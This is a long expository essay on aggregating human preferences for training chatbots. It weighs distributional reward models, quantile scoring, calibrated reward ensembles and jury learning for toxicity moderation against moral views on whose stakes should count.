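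They tested the method on the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees. After setting aside about a tenth of the data to help choose the groups, they had 3,369 respondents. They evaluated six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They treated rescaled ratings as welfare and used them to simulate one comparison per person, in which the person always chose the coffee she had rated higher. They then measured welfare from the ratings of people whose comparisons they had not used. All the methods had to stay fairly close to an equal mixture of the four coffees, so none could serve any coffee more than about 73 per cent of the time.

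| Method | Average distortion for the worst-off group in each run |
|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 |
| Equal mixture, no training | 1.12 |
| Same method with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

A distortion of 1.28 means that the group got roughly 78 per cent of the welfare it would have had from its own best mixture, and 1.08 means about 93 per cent. Both ways of training a single mixture for everybody raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than no training would have. The groupwise method beat the untrained mixture by only 0.04, so most of its advantage over Nash learning comes from avoiding this harm. In a second study, an AI model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. The corresponding distortions were 1.07 for the groupwise method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for the equal mixture, which did badly partly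 because two of the six answers were wrong.

The coffee result is encouraging because the theoretical guarantee didn't apply, since the simulated people never wavered. But the researchers chose the groups by judgment after seeing part of the data, and a person who gets the wrong coffee loses very little. The guarantee also concerns averages within groups, so a user with unusual needs can lose to the majority in each of her groups just as she could in the whole population.

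Estimates for small groups also require a lot of data, because the error depends on how many annotators belong to the group. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, developers need about a hundred times as many annotators in total to make its estimate as accurate as one for the whole population.

### When everyone needs the same response

Personalisation fails when the chatbot knows nothing relevant about the user. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if the available information is unrelated to what people want, no groupwise method can improve on the original worst-case limit. A student may not mention her family's income, and a person recovering from an eating disorder may have good reasons not to tell a company. The chatbot could easily ask users who request a meal plan whether they want calorie figures, but this works only when developers already know that the figures matter to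 someone.

In other cases the claims conflict no matter how much the chatbot knows. A platform must either leave a hateful post up or take it down, and the same decision applies to the post's author and its targets. A teacher who asks for one worksheet will give it to the whole class. The people with the strongest claim may not be users, as with copyright holders whose stories a chatbot could imitate. Giving each user what she wants doesn't help them and may well leave them worse off.

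### Ways of asking about strength

The least demanding change is to ask each annotator for two comparisons and keep her answers together. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this adds. It models a response as a list of features, such as length or tone, and a person's utility as a weighted sum of those features. In this model, one comparison per person is enough to identify the response with the highest average welfare, provided developers can vary the features freely and ask enough people.

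Ge and colleagues make stronger assumptions than Gölz and colleagues, which explains the apparent contradiction. They assume that everyone's preferences have the same overall strength, so people differ only in which features they care about. Someone who cares a lot about the grant must then care less about everything else, so she will decide most comparisons based on the grant, even when the responses differ in other ways. Someone who cares only slightly about it will usually decide based on other features. With enough varied comparisons, the totals therefore reflect the average strength of feeling about the grant.

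Even under these assumptions, one comparison per person does not reveal how welfare is spread. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian would prefer the first. Single comparisons also cannot distinguish a population indifferent between two responses from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences, since both produce a 50–50 vote.

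Asking each person for a second comparison can show how strongly they prefer a response. Suppose the company asks each person about calorie figures in a breakfast plan and again in a dinner plan, and the plans also differ in other ways. People with strong feelings about the figures will answer the same way both times, while people who barely care will often switch. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. Comparing individual claims requires this distribution because an average does not show whether a few people have a lot at stake.

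They also prove that one question per person is enough if people can mark a preference as strong and everybody uses the same threshold for "strong". Some datasets already include such labels, and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) uses them to train a chatbot directly. The training requires a larger gap between the two responses for a strong preference than for a weak one. The paper's best method also adjusts for response length and for how uncertain the judgments on each prompt seem to be. An automated judge preferred its responses to those from standard training in 65 to 68 per cent of cases. The labels may well have helped, but they record how much better an annotator thought one response was, not how much better off it would make anybody.

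Another small change is to ask people to choose the best of three responses. Halpern and colleagues report that, under suitable conditions, these choices give almost complete information about a population's utilities. This result depends on a particular model of how people choose, so a company whose annotators choose differently could draw the wrong conclusions.

Developers can record response times without asking annotators any extra questions. If people decide faster when they care more, a quick answer suggests a strong preference. But someone who skimmed both responses can also answer quickly, and someone with a lot at stake may read carefully and take longer.

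Ratings seem the most direct method, and the coffee study relied on them. Using them means assuming that a step from 20 to 30 means as much as one from 80 to 90, and that different people mean the same thing by the same number. The inconsistent ratings in PRISM show that even one person may not always mean the same thing by the same number.

### Comparing people and discouraging exaggeration

All these methods need a way to put different people's stakes on one scale, which Harsanyi's theorem does not supply. Gölz and colleagues do it by assuming that everyone has the same η. Without that assumption, a person who chooses her favourite 61 per cent of the time might have little at stake, or a lot at stake but be tired. Khorasani and colleagues make the equivalent point about prompts. Choices reveal only the gap in reward divided by the amount of noise, so doubling both leaves the pattern of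 choices unchanged.

Ge and colleagues instead assume that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall. Older work on distortion often assumes that each person's utilities add up to 1, or that a person's best response is worth 1 and their worst 0. These assumptions are convenient, but they remove the differences that matter in the meal-plan case. If everyone's scale runs from 0 to 1, someone the calorie figures would make ill counts the same as someone who finds them slightly annoying.

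Some of the moral views need more precise comparisons than others. For claim-by-claim comparison, developers only have to judge whose claim is strongest. For full aggregation, they need to know how many times larger one stake is than another, because they have to add them. Limited aggregation requires this too, both for adding claims and for deciding which ones are relevant. Asking about concrete effects, such as whether a response would cause a relapse or waste ten minutes, would probably help developers more in judging which claim is strongest than in judging how many times larger one stake is than another.

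Once annotators know that stronger preferences count for more, they also have a reason to exaggerate, as they can under the Borda rule. Full aggregation is fairly resistant to a single annotator who exaggerates. In Profile 2, one of the two people with 10 at stake would have to report more than 88 to change the result. Under claim-by-claim comparison, any one of the other 98 people could reverse the decision by reporting 11.

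Under limited aggregation, one person can change the result by exaggerating. In Profile 3, the 98 people with 4 at stake win because their claims pass the one-fifth threshold. If one of the two people with 10 at stake claims 21 instead, the threshold rises to 4.2 and all 98 claims drop out.

A maximum score stops people from reporting enormous stakes, but if everyone reports the maximum, adding up the scores amounts to a majority vote. Developers could instead give each person a fixed number of points to divide among many questions, so that exaggerating on one question leaves fewer points for the others. But this again assumes that everyone has the same total at stake.

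Paid annotators who judge replies meant for others have little reason to lie, but they also have no personal stake in the replies. Developers most need to measure the stakes of the people the replies affect, and those people have a motive to exaggerate, so it is more important to check what later happened to them.

### Preferences about how benefits are shared

Annotators may also have views about how a chatbot should treat different people overall, and comparisons never reveal some of these views. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study a single person who holds several priorities at once, such as helping as many people as possible and leaving nobody with too little.

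In their example, a system hands out two equally valuable goods, one at a time, to two people, Ann and Bob. An egalitarian wants each of them to get one. If we ask her who should get the first good, she picks whoever won't get the second. If she doesn't know who that is, her reasons for favoring Ann and for favoring Bob cancel out, and her other priorities determine her answer, just as they would if she didn't care about equality.

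Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority balances out in this way on every question, no number of comparisons can reveal that it exists. The result depends on the person giving both possibilities equal weight. If she assumed that Bob usually gets the other goods, she would lean towards Ann. Many egalitarian priorities don't balance out exactly, but a developer who treats each comparison as a separate judgment can still misread her in those cases.

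A chatbot's annotators are in a similar position. One of them might accept a slightly worse answer for most students if low-income students otherwise get little help from the chatbot. But comparing two answers to one prompt doesn't show her how the chatbot treats those students elsewhere, so she can't apply that view. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities directly, in words and through structured questions, and using the answers to interpret their comparisons.

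## Distributional reward models on helpfulness and harmlessness data

Bradley–Terry pooling gives each response a single score, so a response that everybody finds acceptable can score the same as one that most people like and a few can't bear. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that pooling follows Borda scores, proposed distributional preference learning, in which a reward model can tell these responses apart by giving each one a spread of scores. The spread represents disagreement, so it would remain even with unlimited comparisons. A developer can use the spread to penalise responses that some people would score very badly.

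### Learning a spread of scores

The mean-and-variance version gives each response a bell curve with an average score μ and a standard deviation σ. To predict a comparison, the model imagines drawing one score from each response's curve and declares the higher one the winner. When an annotator prefers response *a* to response *b*, the loss is

Loss = −log Φ( [μ(*a*) − μ(*b*)] / √[σ(*a*)² + σ(*b*)²] )

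where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

The wider a response's spread, the closer the model's predictions are to 50 per cent. Suppose *a* has an average score 2 points above *b*'s. If both responses have a σ of 1, the model predicts that *a* wins 92 per cent of the time. If *a* has a σ of 3 instead, the prediction falls to 74 per cent. Training therefore widens the spread of a response that loses surprisingly often to weak rivals and wins surprisingly often against strong ones.

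The categorical version uses ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1 and gives each response a probability for every score. Its loss is

Loss = −log [ P(*a* scores higher than *b*) + ½ P(*a* and *b* score the same) ]

The model calculates these probabilities from all 100 combinations of a score for *a* and a score for *b*. Unlike a bell curve, a categorical distribution can have several peaks, so it can represent a response that 98 per cent of people rate highly and 2 per cent rate at zero.

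To measure how much disagreement a whole dataset hides, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt a statistic from regression:

r² = (variance of average scores across responses) ÷ (the same variance + average variance within each response's spread)

If responses' average scores have a variance of 9 and the scores for a typical response have a variance of 1, r² is 0.9. Differences between responses then account for 90% of the variation, and hidden context, such as who the annotator was, accounts for the other 10%. Because r² is a ratio, it would be the same if everyone had ten times as much at stake.

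### Mixing two kinds of labels

In 2023 the researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in some of its comparisons and the less harmful one in the rest. A reward model trained on both kinds of comparison has no information about which instruction an annotator was following.

At first, the prompts revealed which instruction the annotators had followed, because most of the harmlessness labels concerned requests designed to elicit harmful behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite instruction. They then trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B, which is small and old by current standards.

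Mixing the helpfulness and harmlessness labels lowered r², as expected. For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 with helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 with harmlessness labels alone, and 0.53 with both. For the categorical version, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53, and 0.41. The two versions give such different values for the same data that only the drop is informative.

The researchers also collected 187 pairs of chatbot responses, each with one safe and one harmful response, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher. For the distributional models, they compared responses first by the average of each response's distribution of scores, then by its 0.01 quantile, the score that only 1 per cent of the distribution falls below. Helpfulness accuracy is how often a model agreed with annotators about which response to an ordinary request was more helpful.

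| Reward model trained on mixed labels | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The categorical model with quantile scoring scored the harmful response higher in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, and its helpfulness accuracy was only two points lower. The improvement came entirely from using the quantile, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when scored by their averages. A standard model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher in just 3.7 per cent of pairs, but its helpfulness accuracy was no better than chance.

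This is good evidence that a low quantile can detect a conflict between two instructions. It is weaker evidence that a low quantile can detect a minority view, because about half the labels followed each instruction, and a view reflected in half the labels is much easier to detect than one held by 2 per cent of annotators. The annotators and GPT-3.5 were also applying a standard they had been given, which is the extension job in Coyne's terms, so none of the labels expressed a labeller's own claim.

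### Scoring by the worst one per cent

Quantile scoring looks like a promising way to protect a few people with a lot at stake. In the best case, the developers of the meal-plan chatbot would know everyone's stakes exactly. Suppose the plan without calorie figures is worth 0 to everybody, and the plan with figures is worth a little more than 0 to most people and −10 to those it would harm. Quantile scoring then selects the plan with figures only if that plan's 0.01 quantile is above 0.

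| Who is affected by the figures | 0.01 quantile of the true spread | 0.01 quantile of a bell curve with the same mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| Profile 2: 98 gain 1 each, 2 lose 10 each | −10 | −2.8 |
| Profile 3: 98 gain 4 each, 2 lose 10 each | −10 | −0.8 |
| 199 gain 1 each, 1 loses 10 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 199 gain 4 each, 1 loses 10 | 4 | 1.6 |

With the true spread, the rule leaves out the figures in both profiles, as claim-by-claim comparison does. Limited aggregation would include them in Profile 3, where the 98 have claims strong enough to count. But when the figures harm only one person in 200, the rule ignores her claim, even if they would kill her. This is because the quantile disregards claims that few people hold, however strong they are. None of the moral views has a cut-off like this, and the one in limited aggregation depends on how strong a claim is.

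A bell curve has no such cut-off, because one very low score widens the whole curve. In the table, using the curve protects the one person in 200 when the others gain 1 each, but not when they gain 4 each. The resemblance to limited aggregation is coincidental, because the curve widens just as much when a few people benefit greatly.

The college-admissions chatbot shows how badly this can fail. Of every 100 customers, 20 would gain 10 each from reading about the Pell Grant and 80 would gain 1 each from other content. The grant response has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, so a bell curve puts its 0.01 quantile at −7.3, although nobody's gain would be below 0. The other content has a mean of 0.8, a standard deviation of 0.4 and a 0.01 quantile of −0.1, so the rule chooses it. All three moral views favour the grant response, but the rule rejects it because the large gains to a minority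 raise its standard deviation.

Even the true spread doesn't help these students, because the worst-off 1 per cent gain nothing under either response and so the responses tie. The rule compares how people fare at the bottom of each spread, not how much anyone would gain from a switch. If the scores also reflected how badly off low-income students are to begin with, the rule would favour the grant, but there is no reason for a reward model that scores responses to include that.

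Developers could protect the one in 200 by using the 0.001 quantile instead, but they would need many thousands of annotators to estimate it, and it would give a veto to any group larger than one in a thousand. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn against catering to the most extreme preferences when they compare Borda scores with averages, but that warning applies more strongly to their own quantile rule. If 2 per cent of annotators gave the lowest possible score to any response that recommended vaccination, the rule would favour evasive medical answers. The same low score can come from someone with a serious illness or a fierce prejudice.

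### What the fitted spread leaves out

In practice the model has to learn its spread from comparisons, which do not reveal how much people have at stake. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for bell curves, multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Khorasani and colleagues made the same point about noisy choices.

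That result concerns the scale of all the responses together, but the model can also get the value of one response wrong relative to another. Suppose a hundred people compare three meal plans. Everybody values the plain plan at 0. The chatty plan is worth 1 to 80 people and −1 to the other 20, who find it slightly annoying. The plan with calorie figures is worth 1 to 80 people and −10 to a different 20, whom it would harm. If people always choose what they prefer, the chatty plan and the one with figures each beat the plain plan by 80 to 20. Against each other, 20 people choose the chatty plan, 20 choose the one with figures, and the other 60 are indifferent and pick at random.

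Swapping the names of the chatty plan and the plan with figures would not change the results. A model fitted to these results has no basis for giving the two plans different spreads, so a quantile rule scores them equally, although one annoys people and the other makes them ill. If people waver more when they care less, the data contain weak evidence of the difference, but that evidence has all the problems described earlier.

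The size of a majority does not measure how strongly people hold their preferences. In *Beyond the Binary* (2024), Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues used a language model to simulate ten judgments on each pair of responses, then trained a reward model to separate the two responses further when more of the ten agreed. They describe the level of agreement as the strength of the group's preference, but an 8–2 split produces 60 per cent of the maximum margin however strongly the two dissenters feel.

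A spread of scores for each response also doesn't show who dissents. Suppose responses A and B are each worth 10 to half the population and nothing to the rest. If the same half benefits from both, nobody has a stake in the choice, but if different halves benefit, everybody has 10 at stake. The two spreads are identical in both cases, so even a model that predicted them perfectly could not compare claims, which depend on how each person fares under both responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues' losses avoid the issue by drawing the two scores independently, as if one person had judged A and somebody else had judged B. Allowing the scores to be correlated does not solve it, because *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that infinitely many sets of averages and correlations can produce the same pairwise probabilities.

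For the same reason, a developer who looks at spreads across thousands of prompts can't tell whether different people lose each time or the same few lose repeatedly.

An 80–20 split may not reflect any lasting disagreement. It can arise because 20 annotators in 100 firmly prefer the less popular response, or because everyone wavers and picks the more popular one 80 per cent of the time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that asking some annotators the same question twice distinguishes these cases. If opinions are firm, two different annotators disagree 32 per cent of the time and no one changes their own answer. If everyone wavers, both kinds of disagreement occur 32 per cent of the time. The gap between the two rates measures lasting disagreement, and letting annotators decline to choose shows how many had no preference. Both methods are useful and fairly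 cheap, but neither distinguishes a firm, mild preference from an intense one.

### Tests on real disagreement

Later studies have tested distributional models on data where several people judged the same responses. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, used the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets to test whether models could recognise pairs of responses on which annotators strongly disagreed. Models trained with the original mean-and-variance loss did poorly. The study scored each model by the probability that it rated a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random pair on which annotators agreed, so guessing scores 0.5.

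The 2023 loss scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, while models with a single score did slightly worse than guessing. Models trained with the 2023 loss also predicted individual annotators' choices correctly only 53 and 57 per cent of the time, compared with 65 and 68 per cent for Bradley–Terry models trained on the same labels. But when Fang and colleagues trained a bell-curve model on vote shares from four datasets, it did about as well as Bradley–Terry. The studies used different training set-ups and benchmarks, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

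Richer labels help, but detection is still far from reliable. When Zhang and colleagues used annotators' ratings of whether a response was slightly or significantly better, and allowed for similar responses getting similar scores, accuracy recovered and detection rose to 0.62 on MultiPref. On HelpSteer2, a model that learned the distribution of annotators' 1-to-5 ratings reached 0.65.

The most flexible model so far is in *Diffusion Reward Models* by Wang, He and colleagues (2026). They object that a bell curve has only one peak, whereas about 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 responses they examined had both low and high helpfulness ratings. Their model uses a technique from image generators to turn random noise into scores, and repeated runs produce a distribution that can take any shape. On a scale from 0 to 4, its helpfulness distributions were on average 0.80 points away from the real ratings,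 compared with 1.03 for a baseline that used the overall distribution of ratings for every response.

The model's distribution had separate peaks for 63 per cent of the responses that drew both low and high ratings, but also for 38 per cent of the responses on which people nearly agreed. A developer who sent every response with separate peaks to a human reviewer would therefore get many false alarms.

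Even a perfect detector would mostly find disagreements of little moral weight. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and found that length contributed to 38 per cent of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2. Refusals on safety grounds contributed to 16 per cent in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2. A rule that penalises wide spreads will therefore often penalise a response for being long.

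Scoring responses by the lower part of their spread has produced only small gains with the newest model. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each response's average and used the result to pick the best of several responses. Accuracy rose in every test, by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. With the true stakes in the admissions case, the same formula gives the grant response 0.4 and the other content 0.64, so even this mild penalty ranks the worse option first.

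Fang and colleagues report clearer benefits after fixing the scale. They add two labels to each response, showing whether it meets a low standard of quality and whether it meets a high one. If people's opinions follow a bell curve, the shares who say yes to each determine its mean and width. Suppose the standards are at −1 and 1. If 84 per cent of people say the response meets the low standard and 16 per cent say it meets the high one, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1. If the shares are 69 and 31 per cent, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 2.

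With these labels, lower quantiles selected better responses, as judged by a separate reward model. But that model gives each response a single score, so the test can't show whether anyone in a minority was better off. The extra labels also came from other AI models, not from the people affected. A developer could instead ask those people whether a response would leave them seriously worse off, which would connect the low standard to their individual claims.

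Some methods that look like quantile scoring protect minorities only while data are scarce. *DARC* (2026) ranks responses by a cautious estimate of average satisfaction, which lowers the score of controversial responses because their averages are harder to estimate precisely. The main part of the penalty halves whenever the number of ratings quadruples. With enough ratings, the method picks the response with the highest average, as full aggregation would.

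### Reward ensembles that reproduce the split

Another approach keeps conflicting views in separate reward models. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) train a small ensemble of reward models and give each a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that prefer one response equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

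An ensemble can match splits that no set of Bradley–Terry scores can. In the earlier example with three responses about college, 60 customers shared one ranking and 40 shared another. An ensemble with one reward model for each ranking, weighted 60 and 40, reproduces every split exactly, whereas Bradley–Terry fitting reversed the majority preference for essay advice over the overview of costs.

In practice, Halpern and colleagues train one reward model on the vote shares, then train each additional model on the remaining errors. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models matched the votes on new prompts better than any single reward model that always sides with the majority could. This is a weak baseline, because such a model in effect predicts that every vote will be unanimous. The method doesn't need to know who the annotators were, but without that information it can't recover the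 real groups among them, because many different mixtures of opinion fit the same votes.

A calibrated ensemble records that dissent exists, which a majority label does not. But a chatbot usually has to give one response, and as Chua and colleagues point out, a method that respects diversity can lose it again at that step. If the developers pick the response with the most weight behind it, Profile 2 goes to the 98, exactly as in a majority vote. Halpern and colleagues suggest three other ways to use an ensemble:

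- The chatbot can show several responses or merge them into one. Merging could produce the useful compromise of a single line about the Pell Grant. Showing several meal plans would put the calorie figures in front of the people they harm.
- It can use the reward model that best fits a preference the user has stated, which works if the user is willing to state it and nobody else is affected.
- It can choose a reward model at random, in proportion to the weights. The two people in Profile 2 would then get the safe plan 2 per cent of the time.

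Random choice can neglect even a large group, because an ensemble can match how people split on every pair of responses without matching their first choices. Suppose people are spread evenly over all six possible rankings of three responses, A, B and C. Every pair splits 50–50, and each response is the favourite of a third of the population. An ensemble with half its weight on the ranking A, B, C and half on C, B, A also splits every pair 50–50, so it is perfectly calibrated. But neither of its reward models puts B first, so the third of people who most want B might never get it. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that overcoming it would require asking people to rank or choose among more than two responses.

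They also prove that developers can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population, with little loss of calibration. This is meant to exclude views that would endorse behaviour most people strongly reject, but the test counts disagreements without considering their stakes. Suppose the two people in Profile 2 disagree with the other 98 about calorie figures, and everyone agrees about everything else. A reward model that matches the two then disagrees with the population 49 times as often as one that matches the 98. It is therefore removed if the developers exclude any model that disagrees more than 11 times as often as the best one. The ensemble's average squared error rises by at most 0.0004, but it now predicts that all hundred people want the figures, so its output doesn't show that the two were overridden.

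## Jury learning in toxicity classification

A calibrated ensemble weights each view by the share of annotators who hold it. Developers may want to choose different weights, for example to give people whom a post could hurt more say than bystanders. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a toxicity classifier that lets them choose which groups of annotators sit on a simulated jury and how many seats each group gets.

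### How the simulated jury works

Gordon and colleagues used a public dataset of 107,620 social media comments. Five annotators had rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The pool contained about 17,000 annotators, most of whom had rated only 20 comments. The system reaches a verdict on a new comment in four steps:

1. A model predicts how each annotator would rate the comment. It combines information about the text, the annotator's past ratings and the groups she belongs to, much as a film service predicts what a viewer will think of a new release.
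2. The practitioner fills 12 seats by describing who should sit in each, such as a conservative or a Black woman.
3. The system randomly draws annotators who fit the descriptions and takes the mean of their predicted ratings. (If the labels are yes or no, it takes a majority vote.)
4. It repeats the draw to get 100 juries and uses the median of their 100 means. A result of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counts as toxic.

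Using the median keeps one unusual draw of jurors from determining the verdict. The practitioner can also look up each juror's predicted rating, the share of juries that would have decided differently, and the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse the verdict, none of which a majority label preserves.

### The juries that moderators chose

Eighteen moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord, designed juries for an imaginary platform after reading sample comments, and the researchers analysed 16 of the juries. On average, 74 per cent of the annotators who labelled a comment in the dataset were White. The share of non-White people was 2.9 times as high in the moderators' juries, or about nine seats in twelve. The share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high, partly because the dataset contained very few non-binary annotators.

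On average, these juries changed 13.6 per cent of the decisions made by a standard classifier trained on pooled ratings. The changes tended to affect contentious comments. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46.4 per cent of the time about comments whose decision changed and 37.2 per cent of the time about the rest.

The moderators' choice of jury seats may not explain all of the 13.6 per cent of decisions that changed, because the jury system also predicts ratings better than the standard classifier. On 550 comments that ten people had rated, its average error in predicting their mean rating was 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. Some decisions would therefore probably have changed even if the moderators had copied the dataset's own mix of annotators. The study also didn't test whether the changed decisions were better.

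### Predicting individual annotators

A simulated jury is useful only if the model predicts each juror's ratings accurately. Gordon and colleagues' model predicted individual annotators' ratings with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for the standard classifier, which predicts the same rating for everyone. A version given an annotator's group memberships but not her individual identity had an error of 0.81, so group membership accounted for only about a third of the improvement. The full model also narrowed the gaps in error between groups. The standard classifier's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, while the full model's errors were 0.65 and 0.62.

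Later work also finds that annotators' past ratings are more informative than their demographics. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), training language models on annotators' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of their ratings, but training on their past ratings improved predictions by a fairly large margin.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) retested jury learning on five datasets. It was often second-best, but did much worse on the toxicity ratings for which Gordon and colleagues had designed it. This may be because only 40 per cent of annotators overlapped between the training and test data there, compared with at least 85 per cent in the other datasets, so the model often had no past ratings to use. That can't be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues'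 own model did best on the same split. But the two models performed about equally well when their predictions for each comment were averaged. A jury's verdict is also an average, so some errors about individuals may cancel out.

### What a seat measures

Suppose a post threatens a minority group, and everyone else sees nothing wrong with it. If a jury of 12 decides by majority in a yes-or-no vote, the minority needs seven seats to have the post marked toxic, however serious the threat is.

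With graded ratings, the strength of each juror's judgment affects the result. If the minority's jurors rate the post 4 and the others rate it 0, the minority needs three of the twelve seats to bring the mean to the threshold of 1. With two seats, the mean is 0.67 and the minority loses. The minority would still lose if the post were ten times as harmful to its members, because the highest possible rating is 4.

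The scale restricts strong claims in the other direction even more. Suppose minority jurors want to keep up a post that uses a slur their group has reclaimed. They rate it 0 and the other jurors rate it 2. The minority needs seven seats to bring the mean below 1, the same number it would need to win a yes/no vote, because six seats only bring the mean down to 1.

Some evidence suggests that graded ratings carry useful information. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses, then trained several models on the ratings. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22 per cent more than training on yes/no versions of them, though the yes/no versions also left out every neutral answer. Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53 per cent more than taking a majority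 vote. Averaging them did nearly as well, even though it leaves only one label per response, as a majority vote does, so the benefit probably came more from the grades than from the extra labels. However, an AI model scored the toxicity, and less toxic responses are not necessarily fairer to the people who objected.

A jury that votes on rankings also leaves out how much each juror has at stake. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes giving each juror a personal reward model, having these models rank a chatbot's possible responses, and choosing the winner with a voting rule. If all of a juror's rewards were multiplied by ten, her ranking and therefore her ballot would stay the same.

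Freedman tested the method on simulated annotators whose values were meant to resemble those of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. On a question about gender equality, juries of 30, each drawn from one period, usually chose different responses. A mixed jury usually chose the 16th-century favourite when only first choices counted, and the 20th-century favourite under the Borda rule. The result thus depended on who was on the jury and on the voting rule, but not on how much anyone had at stake.

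### Giving seats to the people affected

Juries come closest to weighing claims when the seats go to the people a post affects. Gordon and colleagues' system allows this by letting the jury vary with the post. In their example, six seats are fixed and the other six go to women if a post mentions #MeToo or to Black jurors if it mentions #BLM. Ten of the 16 moderators also said they had given priority to groups that the sample comments targeted, and seven considered which groups had relevant experience or knowledge.

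In principle, such a jury could reproduce full aggregation if each side got seats in proportion to its total stake, because the side with the larger total would then win the vote. In Profile 1 of the meal-plan example, the 20 people whom calorie figures would harm have a total stake of 200, and the other 80 have a total of 80. The 20 would get about nine of the 12 seats and win. In Profile 2, the two people at risk have a total stake of 20 against 98 for everyone else, so they would get two seats and lose.

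A practitioner who prefers claim-by-claim comparison could give those two people seven seats. One who prefers limited aggregation would give them seven in Profile 2 but at most five in Profile 3, even though their number and stakes are the same in both. A practitioner can therefore allocate seats to produce the verdict of any of the three moral views, but only after measuring the stakes and deciding, without help from the vote, how to weigh them.

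Practitioners don't know the stakes, so they use group membership as a guide. This may well be better than an ordinary majority vote when a post attacks a recognisable group. But a rule based on hashtags will miss a threat that contains none, and Fleisig and colleagues found that automatic methods for identifying a post's target make many mistakes. The post's author also has a stake in whether it stays up, but none of the reasons that Gordon and colleagues identified in the moderators' answers concerned the author.

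A jury hand-picked this way can't speak for the public under Coyne's authority model, which calls for a random or representative panel. Its authority could instead come from the people affected agreeing on the seats. Gordon and colleagues describe an imaginary news-sharing site whose members do this, and also recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their juries.

### People the jury still overrides

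Members of a group can be overruled by others in the same group. Suppose a joke about domestic abuse would badly upset one woman in ten, who would rate it 4, while the other nine would rate it 0. Even if women fill all 12 seats, the joke counts as toxic only when at least three jurors are women it would upset. That happens in about 11 per cent of juries, so the median verdict is "not toxic". The practitioner can see that 11 per cent of juries would call the joke toxic, but not how much is at stake for the women it would upset.

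Members of the same group often disagree about toxicity. Ali and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.44 among Black participants, 0.35 among White participants, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.38 among both women and men. Giving a group more jury seats therefore doesn't ensure that any particular view within it gets more weight.

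Other people have no seat at all. The moderators could assign seats only by gender, race and political affiliation, so they could not reserve one for a disabled person when a post mocked disability. The system also rejects any group with too few annotators to fill its seats. Gordon and colleagues had to drop an average of 4 per cent of the moderators' seat descriptions because the dataset contained too few people with the specified combination of identities. Leaving people out in either way is a silent override if they had a strong claim, since the system has no predicted rating from them to display.

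The model may also predict a juror's view badly. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, 2026) tested 15 prediction methods on 46 datasets and found larger errors for annotators who disagreed with others more often. With each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the average squared error rose by 2.5 per cent of the squared length of the rating scale, or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. The number of ratings a person had given made no significant difference.

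Jury learning was not among the 15 methods, and careless annotation could also explain the result. Someone who clicks at random will often disagree with others, and no method can predict her labels. The study therefore doesn't show that models predict poorly for people with firm but unusual views.

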